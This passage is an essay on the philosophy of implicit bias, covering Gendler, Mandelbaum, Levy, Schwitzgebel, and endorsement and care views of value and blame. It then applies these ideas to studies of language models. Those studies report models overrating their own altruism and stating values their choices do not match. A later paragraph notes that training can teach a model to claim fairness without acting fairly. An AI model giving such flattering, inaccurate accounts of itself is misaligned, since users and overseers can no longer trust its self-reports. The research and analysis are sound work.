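Her best evidence is a 1990 experiment by Paul Rozin and colleagues. People watched an experimenter pour sugar into two empty bottles, then chose which to label "sucrose, table sugar" and which to label "not sodium cyanide, not poison". They were reluctant to drink Kool-Aid sweetened from the second bottle, even though it was labeled as not poison and they can hardly have believed otherwise. She also cites an experiment in which students walked more slowly after reading words about old age, but a larger study failed to reproduce that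 result in 2012.

Schwitzgebel objects that habits respond to evidence too. Someone who starts parking in a new lot soon walks toward it without thinking. Juliet's stated view, by contrast, may be tied to her politics, so she might be slow to change it if the evidence turned against it. Her bias also includes judgments about particular people, such as that an applicant isn't very bright, which seem much more like beliefs than a shudder does. He agrees with Gendler about the Skywalk, where the visitor's reactions depart from her belief in only one narrow way. Alief seems to describe that case well but Juliet's poorly.

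### Unconscious beliefs and patchy endorsements

In *Attitude, Inference, Association*, Mandelbaum (2014) argues that implicit bias comes from unconscious beliefs. On this view, a biased person believes that Black men are dangerous, rather than merely associating them with danger. Mandelbaum's test is whether reasoning can change the bias. If a bell makes someone hungry because it used to come before dinner, no argument will stop the hunger. An implicit attitude that responds to arguments must therefore be more than an association.

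In a 2005 experiment by Gawronski and colleagues, people learned to dislike a stranger and then heard that the stranger disliked someone else. Their implicit attitude toward that other person became positive. It should have become negative if unpleasant associations just added up, so the participants seem to have reasoned that an enemy's enemy is a friend.

In a 2009 study by Brinol and colleagues, people read strong or weak arguments for hiring more Black professors. The strong arguments were that this would bring better professors and smaller classes at no extra cost, while one of the weak ones was that it would make the university look trendy. Both versions mentioned Black professors equally often, but only the strong arguments improved race IAT scores. Mandelbaum takes this as evidence of reasoning. But smaller classes are also a more pleasant thing to associate with Black professors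 than trendiness, so an association could explain the result. The experiment on enemies' enemies is harder to explain by association.

Levy (2014), in *Neither Fish nor Fowl*, agrees that implicit attitudes are more than associations but doubts that they are beliefs, because they respond to other thoughts too unevenly. Anyone who believes that a bottle does not contain poison can infer that it is safe to drink. Whatever made Rozin's participants hesitate was apparently unaffected by the word "not". Levy calls such a state a patchy endorsement because it enters into only some of the inferences that a belief would.

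He gives another example in a blog post, *Implicit attitudes and moral responsibility*. People will pay more for clothes that a celebrity they like has worn, but the premium shrinks if someone has washed them since. People generally like clean laundry, so adding up pleasant associations can't explain the drop. He uses "endorsement" to mean that the state represents something as true, not that the person agrees with it.

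Levy's view fits the mixed evidence, but it would fit almost any mixture of successes and failures. To make firmer predictions, it would need to specify which inferences implicit attitudes can enter into. Nanay (2021), in *Implicit Bias as Mental Imagery*, proposes that implicit biases are mental images rather than beliefs or associations. Most of these theories assume that a separate set of processes operates independently of people's explicit attitudes. Reis-Dennis and Yao, in *'I Love Women'*, argue that implicit bias tests haven't shown this. If they are right, there may be no separate implicit state to classify.

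### Endorsing a value and caring about it

Even if we knew what Juliet believes, we wouldn't know what she values. She could underestimate a student's intelligence and still care a great deal about treating him fairly.

On endorsement views, a value belongs to a person if she endorses it on reflection. The smoker who wishes he didn't want a cigarette values his health, because on reflection he puts it ahead of his craving. Juliet likewise values equality because she endorses it on reflection. The blog post *Belief, willpower, and implicit bias* notes that people tend to identify with their conscious attitudes, which makes this view comforting.

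The view that people's values are the ones they endorse may be too comforting. Schwitzgebel says that he values family over work, and means it. But he leaves for work early, comes home late and is more elated by his rising prestige than by his son's successes at school. On the endorsement view, he has the right values and fails to live up to them. His wife, who scolds him for it, might reasonably say that he doesn't have them. When he asks himself whether he really believes that family is more important, he answers "kind of".

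Reflection can also fail to reveal a bias. In the hiring studies described in Levy's blog post, people choose a man over a woman and cite his qualifications. When researchers swap the two candidates' qualifications, people still choose the man and cite the qualifications he now has. They would probably stand by either decision on reflection.

On care views, a person values what she cares about, and caring involves her feelings and motives as well as her judgments. So Schwitzgebel's elation at his own success counts as evidence of what he values, even if he wishes he didn't feel it. Michael Brownstein argues that behavior influenced by implicit bias can reflect on who someone is because it can reflect what they care about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as an open question whether implicit biases reflect what people care about.

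On care views, spontaneous reactions are evidence of what a person cares about, but biased reactions don't automatically count for more than others. Juliet's shock at open racism is spontaneous too. When she expects less wit from a Black cashier, she is making a prediction, which needn't express a care at all. An automatic dislike of Black people would be better evidence of what she cares about than a stereotype about their abilities, but a sorting task wouldn't show whether that dislike motivates her to do anything.

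Both kinds of view could accept that what Juliet does after learning about her bias is good evidence of what she values. Suppose she starts grading essays without seeing the names, although this takes longer. Her commitment to equality is then guiding her actions, even if the Black students still don't look bright to her next term. If she agrees that she is biased and changes nothing, her commitment looks much weaker.

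### Values and blame

How much we blame someone for a biased decision is a separate question from what he values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example by Washington and Kelly in which two egalitarian men with identical minds evaluate résumés, one in 1980 and the other in 2014. Neither has heard of implicit bias. Washington and Kelly blame only the second man, even though both have the same values, because by 2014 he could and should have known about implicit bias.

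In *Do theories of implicit race bias change moral judgments?*, Cameron, Payne and Knobe (2010) tested how the description of a bias affects blame. In one version, a man named John discriminated against Black people because of a subconscious dislike he didn't know he had. In another, he discriminated despite thinking people should be treated equally. Participants held him considerably less responsible when he was unaware of his bias.

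Calling a bias "unconscious" can therefore excuse the person who has it. The excuse is often doubtful because people can predict their own IAT scores fairly well, though they may not notice how a bias affects a particular decision. The experiment also doesn't establish which attitude people regard as John's real one. Someone could excuse him because he didn't know about his dislike and still think it shows what he is like.

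Levy doubts that we should rely on such intuitions at all. He argues in his blog post that our sense of blame evolved to track beliefs and desires. If implicit attitudes are neither, we may mistake them for hidden beliefs and judge people wrongly.

### What models say they value and what they choose

Researchers have begun to compare what language models say they value with what they choose, on subjects other than group bias. Andric (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?*, gave 24 models three tests of altruism:

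- An association test had them sort words such as "generous" and "greedy" into "self-interest" or "other-interest".
- A questionnaire had them rate their own altruism on 15 items, from 1 to 7.
- A choice task had them advise a friend in 17 situations, such as whether to spend a free Saturday relaxing or helping a neighbor move.

In the choice task, the models had to answer with a single letter. When an earlier version of the task offered a balanced option, every model chose it every time.

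The models averaged .87 on the association test, where 1 is the most altruistic score possible. They chose the altruistic option 65.6 percent of the time, with a range from 48 percent for Mistral Nemo to 85 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. None of the three correlations was statistically significant:

| Measures compared | Correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Associations and choices | .22 | -.19 to .57 |
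| Associations and self-ratings | .34 | -.06 to .65 |
| Self-ratings and choices | .36 | -.04 to .66 |

These results don't support the idea that associations reveal a model's real values, but they don't rule out a moderate relationship between associations and choices. With 24 models, the study had only a 71 percent chance of detecting a correlation of .50. In a pilot with eight models, the correlation between associations and choices was -.63, which shows how unstable correlations from such small samples are.

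The association test was also a poor measure of values. "Generous" describes concern for others by definition, so a model can get a high score just by knowing what the word means. Ten of the models scored above .9, which left little variation to relate to their choices. Andric accepts that the test measures explicit associations between words rather than unconscious attitudes.

Andric's main finding is that models overestimate their own altruism. Their average self-rating was 5.65 out of 7, which he converts to a percentage:

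(5.65 − 1) / 6 = 77.5%

This is about 12 points higher than the share of altruistic choices, and 18 of the 24 models had a gap of more than 5 points. But the two percentages measure different things. A model that rates itself 6 on every item gets 83 percent, but those ratings are not a claim that it would choose the altruistic option 83 percent of the time. The choices are also hard to interpret. In one situation, a stranger is drowning and the friend can swim out or wait for help. Advising the friend to wait counts as selfish, but it may be sensible safety advice.

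Other researchers have found similar gaps. Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, asked models about their values and then had them choose between actions, using about 14,800 actions across 12 cultures and 11 topics. The models' choices often did not match their stated values. Han and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave models personas to play. The personas changed how the models described their own personalities but had little consistent effect on how they behaved. This is stronger evidence than a gap between averages because the researchers changed the models' self-descriptions and checked whether their behavior changed too.

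Sometimes a model's self-description is too unstable to compare with its choices. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) cites a study in which models agreed both that they were introverts and that they were extroverts. In another study it cites, models' moral judgments changed when researchers replaced the label "Case 1" with "(A)". A researcher who finds a gap between what a model says and what it chooses should first check that both stay the same when the prompt is reworded.

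### Applying the verdicts to models

Marley-Payne argues in *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* that when people say one thing and do another, we have to decide whether speech or action makes something a belief. The choice is less clear for a chatbot, because it acts mostly by writing. When it recommends an applicant, for example, the recommendation is both a statement and a decision.

The argument that a loss of control reveals values also applies differently to models. When Ruth suppresses a reaction, she is controlling herself, so it makes sense to ask what she would do without that effort. Alignment training is something developers do to a model. If an association survives it, the developers have failed to control that association, and they also ran the earlier training that produced it. The fact that the model learned the association earlier is no reason to think it is more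 the model's own. Similarly, a base model is not a truer version of the aligned one. It learned to predict both racist pamphlets and civil rights speeches, so it can continue either.

Schwitzgebel's approach is the easiest to apply to models because it starts with patterns of response. We can say that a model rejects prejudiced statements, slightly favors applicants with Black names, and penalizes people who write in African American English, without deciding what it really believes. But Schwitzgebel also counts feelings among the dispositions that make up a belief. If models feel nothing, they lack part of what he means by belief, however consistently they behave.

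Models don't have aliefs in Gendler's sense unless they are conscious, because she says that an alief occurs in the brain of a conscious subject. Levy's patchy endorsements don't obviously require consciousness. One of Bouchouchi's models became neutral about gender in reading exercises but not in bedtime stories, which is much like the unevenness Levy describes. Mandelbaum's view could apply to models too, although calling a belief "unconscious" is only a useful distinction if the model also has conscious beliefs. Researchers could test whether a model's associations respond to reasons by repeating the experiments on argument strength and enemies' enemies.

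Endorsement views are harder to apply to language models, because developers train how a model describes itself. If raters reward a model for saying that it values fairness, it may learn to say so without learning to act fairly, so the statement is weak evidence of what it values. But a value can be genuine even if someone else taught it. Ruth's parents taught her that people are equal, and she can make that value her own.

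The more important difference may be in what happens after a person or model states an attitude. Schwitzgebel cites several philosophers who stress that sincerely stating an attitude commits a person to living up to it. When Juliet notices that she has graded an essay unfairly, she can resolve to read the next one differently. A model can also correct an answer when a user points out a bias. But its weights usually stay the same, so the next user is likely to get the old answer unless the developers retrain the model or give it a memory that keeps the correction for later conversations.

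On care views, the question is partly whether models have feelings, which behavioral tests can't easily settle. We can still ask what a model will consistently protect when doing so gets in the way of something else it is trying to do. Andric's task doesn't test this, because the friend, not the model, gives up the money or the free Saturday. A better test would give a model a long job, such as filling 50 vacancies by a deadline, in which treating applicants fairly takes extra steps and nobody mentions fairness.
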